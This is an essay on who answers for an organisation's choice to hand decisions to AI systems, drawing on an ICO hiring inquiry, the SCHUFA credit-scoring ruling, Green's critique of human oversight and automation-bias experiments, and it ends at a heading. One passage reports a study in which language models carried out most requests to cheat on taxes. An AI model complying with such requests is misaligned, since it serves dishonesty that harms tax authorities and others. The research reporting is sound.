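# Accountability for the decision to delegate to an AI system

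## What is the decision to delegate, and who answers for it?

A decision to delegate is the choice to let an AI system make, shape or carry out a decision, including how much authority the system gets and on what conditions. For example, an employer may let software sift job applications, or a bank may let a score determine who gets a loan. The person or organisation that makes this choice is the delegator, often called the "deployer" in law. The word "delegate" is slightly loose here, because an algorithm is not a legal subject and cannot receive legal authority as a deputy can (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022, *De-Risking Automated Decisions*).

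Accountability for the decision to delegate concerns who must justify the choice to hand a decision to an AI system, to whom they must justify it, and on what evidence. Scrutiny of AI systems usually concerns a later stage, once they are running, and covers how often they err, whether they treat some groups worse, and whether anyone can explain a result.

### One rejected applicant

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its 2026 report *Recruitment rewired*. An employer's tool asks job candidates questions and scores each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager can open every candidate's answers and was trained to review all the scores. In practice, she concentrates on the greens, may look at some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them.

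Suppose a candidate whom the tool rated red complains. She might mean that her own score was wrong, perhaps because the tool misread an answer, which is a complaint about a single output. She might mean that the tool gives too many good people a red, or gives reds more often to people like her. That is a complaint about the system, and an output audit (a test of what a system produces, such as its error rates or its results for different groups) could support it. Or she might blame the manager who rejected her without reading what she wrote.

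Fourth, she could object to the decision to delegate. Somebody at the company chose to buy a scoring tool, placed it at the front of the hiring process, let a red score end an application in practice, and left the manager with more applications than she could read. The other complaints don't cover this decision, because the company could have no good reason for sifting people this way even if the tool were accurate on average and the manager had done all that her workload allowed. A well-justified decision to delegate will also produce some wrong red scores.

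### What it takes to be accountable

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens's article on the government of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than common usage, which applies the word to almost anything good about an institution, and it is the most useful one here. Work on AI still starts from it; *Follow the Norm* (2026) is a recent example.

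The manager is the easiest person to find, but she did not choose the tool. Bovens describes four ways a forum can choose which actor to hold to account when many people were involved. It can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual for their own contribution. He considers the individual approach the most morally adequate. It is also the hardest for an outsider to apply, because committees take decisions in stages and their members move on, leaving what he calls "orphaned decisions". A forum that wants to know why this employer scores applicants will probably have to start with the company and let it trace the choice internally.

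Starting with the manager risks making her a "moral crumple zone", a term that *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) borrows for people who can be punished but have no real discretion. The paper requires that responsibility rest with humans who have both real discretion and something to lose. The term doesn't quite fit the manager, because she was free to open the red files, but she had no say over how many there were.

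The forum for a public body may be a parliament, a court, an auditor or inspector, a professional association, or the public and its interest groups. A private employer answers to fewer forums, chiefly courts and regulators. The rejected candidate can sometimes ask questions herself, but usually only about her own result. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that many employers had standard procedures for contesting a recruitment decision. Such a procedure lets her challenge the output but not the decision to delegate.

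The employer then has to justify the decision to someone who is entitled to judge its reasons inadequate. A paragraph on the careers page about "innovative assessment technology" is at best transparency, which Bovens insists is not enough because no particular forum need ever scrutinise what the organisation has published.

The ICO's own inquiry illustrates the remaining elements. During 2025 it contacted 37 employers that it thought likely to be using automated recruitment tools, according to its *Introduction* to the report. The employers explained their tools, some gave demonstrations, and the ICO received documents including impact assessments (structured written reviews of a system's purpose, risks and safeguards). It then judged that 16 of the employers were probably letting the tools make decisions about candidates, and wrote to each with recommendations, which all 16 agreed to act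 on. Taking part was voluntary, but the ICO reserved the right to act on serious non-compliance. On Bovens's account, the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes any, distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information.

The ICO asked mainly about human involvement, information for candidates, safeguards and the use of sensitive data. Its listed topics did not include whether an employer should have delegated the initial screening of candidates to AI at all. An organisation can therefore be accountable for some parts of a decision to delegate but not for others.

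Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, an account given after the fact. An employer can still be asked to account for delegating to an AI system before the system processes any applications, because the decision to delegate is itself conduct and is already complete. Bovens also allows for accounts in advance. In his example, a parliamentary committee obliges ministers to justify their position before they leave for a meeting in Brussels, and they may have to change it if the committee is not convinced.

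Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) argue in *Accountability in artificial intelligence* that accountability often counterbalances an earlier act of delegation. A principal entrusts a task to an agent, who must then answer for it to the principal or to some other forum. For example, a company board entrusts hiring to its personnel department, which answers to the board. When the department delegates the sifting of applications to an AI tool, no forum can question the tool, so the people who delegated the sifting must remain answerable for it.

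### The parts of the decision

"We decided to use AI in recruitment" covers several choices, and a good reason for one may not be a reason for another.

The first choice is whether to delegate. Caetano and colleagues advise organisations to decide whether AI belongs in a given context before asking how to use it there. The next choice is which task to delegate. The ICO describes a company that gets around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places. The company asks everyone who meets the basic requirements, such as the right to work in the UK, to take an assessment designed to measure personality traits it considers desirable. Checking the right to work and measuring personality are separate tasks. The number of applications is a reason to want help with both, but it isn't evidence that the personality test identifies good apprentices.

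How much authority the system gets is a further choice. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) builds a formal model on exactly this separation: what the AI recommends is one matter, and how much weight the organisation gives the recommendation is another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a convenient scale, on which each step brings something new to answer for:

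| Step | In the hiring case | What someone must answer for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | The tool estimates how well a candidate would do | Whether the estimate is accurate and fair |
| Recommendation | The tool marks her red | Whether the grounds are permissible and sound |
| Decision | The company rejects her | Whether anyone exercised judgement and could have overridden the score |
| Execution | The rejection email goes out and her file closes | Whether there was authority to do this, and whether anyone can undo it |

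Safeguards include human oversight (a person reviews, approves or can override what the system does), a way for candidates to object, and regular checks on results. Limiting the system's authority can compensate for weaker safeguards. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) argues that the person who authorises an action needs access to the relevant uncertainty and a real chance to refuse. If an organisation cannot provide that access, narrowing the action or making it easier to reverse may be more defensible than writing more documentation. For the employer, this might mean letting the tool set the order in which managers read applications, but not letting a red rating alone end an application.

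The last part of the decision to delegate is when to stop. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, requires every delegation to be reversible, on the ground that organisations under pressure to produce tend to "ratchet delegation upward". One way to prevent this is to set a stop condition, a result fixed in advance that obliges the delegator to suspend or withdraw the delegation. Without one, the employer has to decide what counts as failure when it has the most reason not to find any.

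Different people may decide these parts. Procurement may choose the vendor, a personnel director may choose the stage of hiring, and a line manager may, by default, set the minutes per candidate, so an account from any one of them will be incomplete.

### Three kinds of automation

What the delegator has to justify also depends on where the system's decision rule comes from. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) distinguish three possible sources, using college admissions to illustrate the differences.

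In the simplest case, software applies a rule that people have already written. A college, for example, might admit anyone with a test score above a threshold and at least one extracurricular activity. Indiana used a system of this kind to decide who was eligible for welfare. Employers do the same with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant may legally work in the UK. The ICO does not regard the result of such a question as a decision, since the software only enforces a static rule and evaluates nothing about the person.

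A second kind imitates past human judgments. The college trains a model on its admissions officers' past decisions, which reflect all the explicit and implicit factors they took into account. Automated essay grading for the TOEFL, an English-language test, learns from human graders' marks in the same way.

The third kind, predictive optimization, uses machine learning to predict a person's future and makes decisions about that person based on the prediction. Here the college predicts each applicant's grade average at the end of the first year and admits those with the highest predicted averages. The standard example is COMPAS, a tool that courts in the United States have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Wang and colleagues consider this kind illegitimate unless its users can show otherwise.

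When software applies an existing rule, somebody has already made the policy, and the delegator mainly has to show that the software applies it correctly and that nothing important depended on a clerk's discretion. When software imitates past judgments, the delegator has to defend those judgments as a standard worth copying. With predictive optimization, the delegator is making policy. A university that chooses to predict first-year grades, for example, is deciding what admission is for, and it can easily do so while believing it is only buying software.

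Wang and colleagues admit that the boundaries are blurry, and hiring tools are an especially unclear case. According to the ICO, some tools predict how likely a candidate is to succeed in the recruiter's own selection process. This is a prediction about the future, but the outcome is the recruiter's judgment, so the tool is arguably imitating that judgment. A delegator that cannot tell whether it has bought a tool for prediction or imitation cannot say what it needs to justify.

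### Advice that staff always follow

When an AI tool advises a person, whether the organisation has delegated the decision depends on what that person does with the advice. Many organisations would say they have delegated nothing, because the tool advises and the person decides.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders scores for how likely people are to repay, made the same reply. A woman known in the case as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her, and she asked what it held. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its customers made the actual decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) did not accept that only the lenders made decisions. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score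 led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under the EU's data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU's reasoning was partly about who could explain the score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the logic to the applicant, and the bank generally could not because it did not have the information. The Court called this a lacuna in legal protection. But its task was to classify the score, so it took the banks' reliance on the score as given. That reliance is the bank's decision to delegate, and the Court had no occasion to ask how a bank could justify basing its lending on a number it could not explain.

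For employers, the ICO's test is whether a human with the authority, discretion and competence to change a decision can exercise real influence over it before it takes effect. The manager who glances at the red-rated candidates fails that test, so the rejections are automated even though she clicks the button. She reads the green-rated candidates' applications properly, so the employer has delegated rejection but kept selection for itself, perhaps without noticing. The ICO says employers must either give every candidate a meaningful human review or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards.

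Neither "draws strongly" nor "real influence" sets a numerical threshold, and it is hard to see how either could. A careful manager with a good tool would also agree with it most of the time. A high rate of agreement is a reason to check whether she can see the candidates' answers, has time to read them, and is free to disagree. Even under those conditions, reviewers often miss a system's mistakes.

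### Delegation that nobody decided

Sometimes there was no moment of decision to examine. Imagine that a personnel team tries out a scoring tool on one round of graduate applications, while staff still read them as usual. The trial ends and nobody switches the tool off. Two of those readers move to other work. A year later the tool scores every applicant for every post, and no meeting minutes record a decision to use it this way.

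The idea of "imperfect delegation" in Loi and Spielkamp's *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) fits this pilot well, though the paper does not discuss pilots. In ideal delegation, a person hands a task to a system that does what she intends, and she understands how relying on it affects her own beliefs, so she keeps full responsibility. Loi and Spielkamp describe three ways in which real cases fall short: responsibility may be spread across an organisation, someone else may have set the goals and constraints that lead a person to accept the system, or the person may accept it without understanding what it does.

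Loi and Spielkamp's main example is a personnel officer who uses software that rates CVs. Management strongly encourages her to use it by default, her deadlines leave her little choice, and she has been too poorly trained to know that it is unsuited to some of the posts she fills. If she works for a public body and someone asks for her reasons, she can truthfully answer that the rating seemed the fairest and most accurate method available to her. Loi and Spielkamp think that no reasonable questioner should be satisfied with that, but that blaming or punishing her would not achieve accountability either. Her boss, whose choices about training, time and incentives produced the situation, owes the rejected candidate no explanation.

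The drifting pilot has all three defects. The vendor, the trial team and whoever reassigned the staff each contributed to it. Too few staff remain to go back to reading everything. Everyone may have forgotten that the trial covered only graduate posts.

Poor records make this worse, often without any intent to hide. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) call it "unwitting opacity" when the people responsible for a system do not think to record its organisational side. They want records of the whole process, beginning with the system's commissioning. *HAIF* goes further and treats any implicit delegation as a violation, requiring teams to keep a registry of what they have delegated, with how much autonomy and why. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, also calls for any transfer of decision-making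 authority to be explicit and intended. A registry entry can still lack substance, and *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* warns of records that identify who signed but omit the grounds the signatory accepted.

A firm need not be careless to delegate a decision without recognising it. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to thought they were unlikely to be making automated decisions, presumably including many of the 16 that the ICO judged were probably doing so. The ICO had picked employers likely to use such tools, so the figures are weak evidence of how common this is across the economy.

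Even when nobody decided to delegate, the organisation still seems answerable, because somebody had the power to stop the tool after the trial. Leaving it on was conduct, whether or not anyone thought about it. Bovens's corporate route lets a forum ask the organisation to account for the delegation without first finding the individual at fault. The employer would then have to justify the current delegation for every post the tool covers, and a successful trial on one round of graduates would be only a small part of the evidence it needed.

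## Why judge the decision to delegate as well as the outputs?

An organisation could accept that it answers for a tool it left running and still deny that anyone needs to examine the decision to delegate separately. If the results are accurate and fair, and a competent person reviews them, there may seem to be nothing left to justify. The argument that something is left has four premises:

1. Some wrongs occur while a system works as designed, so an output audit misses them.
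2. Human oversight cannot reliably make up for a bad decision to delegate.
3. The delegator had control over the arrangement that the reviewer lacked.
4. Delegating changes how people behave, including what they are willing to ask for.

One premise could be false without making the others false. For example, even if people turned out to be excellent reviewers, a scheme with no legal basis would still be wrong, and no test of its accuracy would show that.

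### Wrongs that are not errors

An auditor normally tests a system's outputs against a standard taken from the delegator. For example, if an employer says that its tool predicts which apprentices will do well, the auditor checks how often the predictions come true. This kind of audit won't show whether the standard itself is wrong.

The clearest case is a decision to delegate that has no legal basis. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for instance, raised debts against welfare recipients by a method that the law did not permit. An agency in that position could apply its formula without error and still have no right to send the debt notices.

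An employer can also train a system on the wrong target. Suppose the employer trains its tool on line managers' ratings because it has no direct measure of skill. For 100 apprentices, the tool agrees with the managers' verdict (good or poor) in 90 cases, and the auditor reports 90% accuracy. If the managers are right about skill in only 60 cases, the tool is right in between 50 and 70. The audit figure is correct, but it measures agreement with managers' opinions. The mistake lies with whoever decided that those opinions were a good enough basis for hiring.

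People also lose a hearing when an algorithm decides their case. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that judges, social workers and other front-line officials need discretion because they meet cases that no rule anticipated. An algorithm applies the rule it has and cannot take account of a reason its designers never considered. If an official would have given a claimant the same answer, an auditor will count her case as correct, although nobody listened to her. How much this matters is debatable, because hearings can be perfunctory, officials can be biased, and Green himself cites evidence that algorithms make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants do. The delegator has to justify the loss of a hearing, but that loss won't always be reason enough not to delegate.

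Better audits of outputs wouldn't remove the need to judge the decision to delegate. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, imagines a city whose management platform sets its own intermediate goals for traffic, energy, policing and repairs. Investment drifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well, and police patrols go where past patrols recorded the most incidents. Santoro points out that the system isn't malfunctioning and that no single decision is clearly an error. A competent output audit would find this drift by comparing spending across neighbourhoods. But the auditor couldn't tell whether the drift was a wrong or a trade-off the city knowingly accepted for efficiency, because that depends on what officials authorised. An audit that also covered legality, purpose and the right to be heard would be judging the decision to delegate.

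### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Organisations usually answer these worries by pointing to a person who reviews the results. Green surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend such review for government algorithms, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the manuals of American risk-assessment tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for human involvement to be "meaningful".

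Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that people cannot do what the policies ask. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Where officials have real discretion, they often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When judges in several American jurisdictions depart from risk scores, they frequently do so to detain people the tool would have released, and they are often harsher toward Black defendants than toward white defendants with the same score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

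Attempts to make review more meaningful haven't helped much. In several studies that Green cites, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and seeing how a model worked made people worse at detecting its errors. Training reduced automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less, but did not remove it.

This leads to the other flaw, which is that a reviewer makes a faulty algorithm seem safe, so officials adopt algorithms they might otherwise reject. Blame then moves from the leaders who adopted the algorithms to the staff who operate them. Austria's public employment service said its algorithm for assessing job seekers was objective and precise, but also defended it as a mere "second opinion" that needed human review. In Detroit, after a false facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest, the police chief and the vendors blamed the investigators.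 Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing and win public approval before using it.

Green also objects that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction. If the agency expects staff to override the algorithm often, Green argues, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

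This argument isn't conclusive, because a reviewer who predicts worse than the tool on average may still have information that the tool lacks, such as that a record is out of date. Green acknowledges that in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

### What newer experiments found

Most of the studies Green cites predate the spread of large language models. Newer experiments mostly support his conclusion, though their findings differ on why oversight fails.

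In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 online participants to screen CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, a participant had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Four were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. For high-status jobs, participants without AI advice chose more white than non-white candidates about 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates, and fell to 9% when the AI recommended only the non-white candidates. When the AI's bias was milder, at levels based on real language models, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor often shifted their choices toward them.

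The study's design gave participants little reason to resist the tool, since the qualified candidates were about equally good and following it did not make any single choice worse. But real reviewers are often in much the same position. Bias is a pattern across many decisions, so it is hard to spot from five CVs.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, some had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the rest had no AI. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these users were just as likely to follow their AI as users of the fair AI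 were. Professionals working without AI favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men.

Yet these professionals often went against the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice. The AI's bias still affected who was successful, as it did in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, where people copied the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's summary of Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

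Reviewers are better at catching errors that are obvious. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes and changes code with little supervision. The agent's code was either correct, failed the automatic checks, or contained a defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the faults that made the checks fail. They often missed the defects that passed, yet felt confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread evidence of the defect. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, several said they had noticed their own inattention only when an output was obviously wrong. When a good job applicant is rejected by mistake, reviewers get no such obvious sign of the error.

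Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced group rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. The experimenters gave 10 correct suggestions first to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong, so these figures don't carry over directly to a clinic.

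Many organisations rely on unsure reviewers to pass cases to someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they will. It found that people with access to AI advice were less willing to decline to answer, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

Other results are more encouraging. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public on a simulated target identification task. The cadets' trust in algorithmic advice was better calibrated. Their training may explain this, but the researchers say they cannot prove it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations of fairness made parole decisions fairer. This conflicts with the studies of explanations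 that Green cites.

The evidence on whether physicians defer to AI is mixed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised study in which physicians deferred to a language model even when it was wrong. But *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which physicians' notes did not differ systematically with or without a chatbot's help. This suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot, though it isn't evidence that they would have caught a serious mistake.

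*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes "approval fatigue", where people who see many confirmation prompts start approving them without scrutiny. However, it also cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that experienced users of AI agents let more actions through automatically but interrupt the agents more often.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that the empirical work is mainly controlled studies of artificial tasks. So this evidence does not show that human oversight never works. A delegator that relies on oversight needs evidence of how well its own reviewers catch the kind of mistake that matters, using the same tool and under the same workload.

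### Who had control?

The delegator chooses the task, the interface and the workload. Cigna, an American health insurer, reportedly let its physicians deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag*. Nobody, however well trained, can examine a claim in 1.2 seconds. A physician could perhaps have refused to work that way, but the company built the process and could have changed it for everyone.

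Reviewers may not feel free to refuse. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, which only the employer could give them.

The delegator's own control has limits, however. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias made the well-known argument that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be responsible for what it does. We normally hold a machine's operator responsible because she can predict and control what it will do. But a machine that learns from experience changes its behaviour as it runs, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it. On his view, it would be unjust to blame either of them for the harm and pointless to blame the machine.

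Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the commanding officer did not choose those targets, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow thought that fighting a war justly requires someone to bear responsibility for such deaths. He concluded that the decision to delegate to these weapons would be unethical because nobody could bear it.

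The usual reply is to trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when she hits someone, but we hold her responsible for the crash because she could control whether to drink before driving. Similarly, a delegator who cannot control each output did control whether to use the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes tracing as finding a human who understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. The hiring manager with more applications than she could read had little influence over how the tool scored people, but her employer could have bought a different tool or none. The employer may not have understood the tool any better than she did, particularly if the vendor kept the method secret, but in that case it chose to rely on a tool it didn't understand.

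Tracing works less well when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Manuel Vargas raised this problem in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). One of his characters makes himself obnoxious as a teenager to be popular. Years later, as a manager, he is cruel to the employees he lays off, which he could hardly have foreseen at school. A delegator might offer a similar excuse for a system that fails unexpectedly.

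The excuse is stronger the more specifically the harm is described. The drunk driver couldn't have known whom she would hit, but she could have known that she might hit someone. An employer may not foresee that its tool will mark down candidates who pause before answering, but it can foresee that an untested tool will reject some good candidates for bad reasons. That is enough to make it responsible for taking the risk. The employer can also learn a lot about the tool before relying on it. If a model stays fixed between updates, the employer can test the version it will use, which would be impossible with the constantly learning machines that worried Matthias.

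If the employer tested the tool properly and it failed because of a change that nobody had reason to expect, it seems wrong to blame the employer. The employer would still have to explain what it had tested and how it responded to the failure, because an organisation can be accountable for something without being at fault.

Tracing responsibility may also lead back to many people, as with the pilot that nobody switched off. This is known as the problem of many hands. In Santoro's imagined city, no single official can fully explain how the system resolved its trade-offs. Each contributor may have acted reasonably given what they knew, so their individual shares of blame might add up to very little.

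This is a good objection to punishing whoever signed the contract, but a weaker one to holding the whole organisation to account, as Bovens's corporate route allows. It also gives a forum a reason to demand a justification before the system goes live. If the organisation must name who is deciding, and on what grounds, responsibility for the decision is easier to trace through its departments.

### What people ask machines to do

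Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues found in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025) that people's aims can depend on how they delegate. The argument so far has treated those aims as fixed.

Their experiments used a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for a one, two cents for a two, and so on. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways:

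| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No delegation | Reported the rolls personally | About 95% |
| Rules | Specified what the machine should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

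A second study, with 801 people, let those in the delegation groups report the rolls themselves if they preferred. About half chose to delegate, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first study. Because the first study assigned people at random, the drop in honesty can't simply reflect dishonest people choosing to delegate.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how morally uncomfortable cheating feels. Participants who write rules have to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die shows a two, while those who set a goal can get the extra money without stating how. This explanation is incomplete, because honesty also fell when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not anticipated.

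The 15% figure probably makes deliberate cheating look more common than it was, because participants who set a goal counted as honest only if they turned a seven-position dial all the way to "maximize accuracy". Someone who stopped one notch short counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories.

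People don't always ask machines for things they wouldn't ask of a person. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, there was no evidence that they requested more cheating from machines than from humans. In a later experiment on tax evasion, the difference was small. On average, people intended machines to declare 83% of their income and humans to declare 85%.

The agents differed much more in whether they obeyed. In the tax experiment, language models carried out about 60% of the requests for full cheating, and human agents roughly a quarter. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and current models may behave differently. The results for rules, examples and goals don't depend on these models, because simple algorithms did the reporting in those experiments.

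In an additional experiment that was more like procurement, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported past rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

The die-roll experiments involved individuals cheating for a few cents, and an employer that buys a hiring tool is not normally trying to deceive anyone. But employers also set goals without spelling out what they imply. A manager who would never write the rule "reject women who might have children" could ask a tool to find people likely to stay for five years, and get much the same result. The experiments didn't test this, but they are a reason for a forum to ask how the delegator instructed the system, since an output audit might show that the tool rejects young women but not whether anyone chose a vague goal to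 avoid writing the rule.

### Do only outcomes matter?

Someone who cares only about results may see little reason to ask how people decided to use a system that does more good than harm.

Two hypothetical councils use AI to rank tenants' repair requests by urgency. The first compares the tool with its own staff for six months, finds that the tool misses fewer emergencies, keeps a phone line for tenants who disagree with their ranking, and sets a failure rate at which it will stop using the tool. That winter the tool ranks an unfamiliar boiler fault as minor, and an elderly tenant ends up in hospital. The second council buys an untested tool after a sales demonstration, uses it for every request, and has no serious incidents that winter.

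A forum that looked only at the winter's results would criticise the careful council and leave the reckless one alone. Suppose an untested tool has a one in five chance of causing serious harm in any year, and a tested tool has a one in fifty chance. Four out of five reckless councils will get through their first year without serious harm and can offer that as proof of good judgement, while one in fifty careful councils will have serious harm to explain. If other councils copy whoever had the better winter, more tenants will get hurt. So even someone who cares only about results should want forums to judge a decision to delegate by the evidence available when the council made it.

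Outcomes still matter. Many people think a reckless person whose actions kill someone deserves more blame than one who happens to harm nobody, even though both were reckless. The careful council also owes its tenant help and an explanation, whether or not it was at fault.

The accident may show that the council was less careful than it seemed. If its six-month comparison ran from April to September, it would have included very few heating failures, and someone should have noticed that before winter. In any case, the council now knows about the boiler fault, and its original reasons for using the tool don't justify continuing to use it unchanged.

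## What must a justification for delegating show?

Whether the careful council's preparations justified using its repairs tool depends on what a justification must show. A council could prepare just as thoroughly and still lack the legal power to rank tenants this way, or it could rank them by something that has little to do with urgency.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, borrows a distinction from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. A decision can be arbitrary because someone applies the rules inconsistently, or because there is no good reason for the rules. A coach who always picks the track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers is consistent, but the choice is still arbitrary. Software can remove a lot of inconsistency, but it doesn't fix rules that lack a good reason, so a justification for delegating has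 to explain why anyone should sort people this way at all.

Three proposals set out what that explanation should cover. Green addresses government agencies, and Wang and colleagues address anyone who makes decisions about people by predicting their future. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) mainly addresses the companies that sell the systems.

### Green's two stages

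Green proposes that an agency write a report before adopting an algorithm for a high-stakes decision. The report must first show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all.

The justification starts with red lines, meaning uses that no improvement could make acceptable. Green's examples are facial recognition and predictive policing, whose critics say that more accurate tools would leave the injustice in place or make it worse. Many governments would dispute those examples, but an agency that does so still has to say which uses it rules out and why its own isn't one of them.

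If no red line applies, the agency considers how much the decision needs human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. By "trustworthy" Green doesn't mean that people trust it. He means that rigorous tests on this particular task show accurate and fair predictions, that the agency can measure the outcome properly, and that outsiders can examine the code, the training data and how the developers built it. Higher stakes call for stronger tests. The two considerations combine as follows:

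| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, using the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, wholly or mostly | People decide, using the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit |

Green treats these as the ends of two scales, since most decisions fall in between. He accepts that too much human involvement could make decisions in the bottom left box worse, so his proposal isn't a general preference for people over machines.

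Where people and an algorithm will work together, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it first on members of the public, because that is quick and low-stakes, and then on the professionals who would use it. Under this proposal, the agency adopts the algorithm only if people decide better with it than without it and can oversee it as the plan requires. The agency then keeps monitoring, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another. Until the agency shows otherwise, everyone should assume that the oversight won't work. That seems a fair assumption, given how reviewers performed in the experiments described earlier.

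The second stage is approval by the public or a body that answers to it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Under it, a department that wants to use a surveillance technology must publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, and the city council discusses the report in an open meeting before voting on it. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

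A vote can settle which goals the agency may pursue, which no test can do. But it can't make an inaccurate tool accurate, and a majority may approve a tool whose mistakes harm other people. Green admits that getting the public to take part properly is an unsolved problem. His second stage also has no obvious equivalent for a private employer, whose applicants don't elect anyone.

### Seven objections to predicting people

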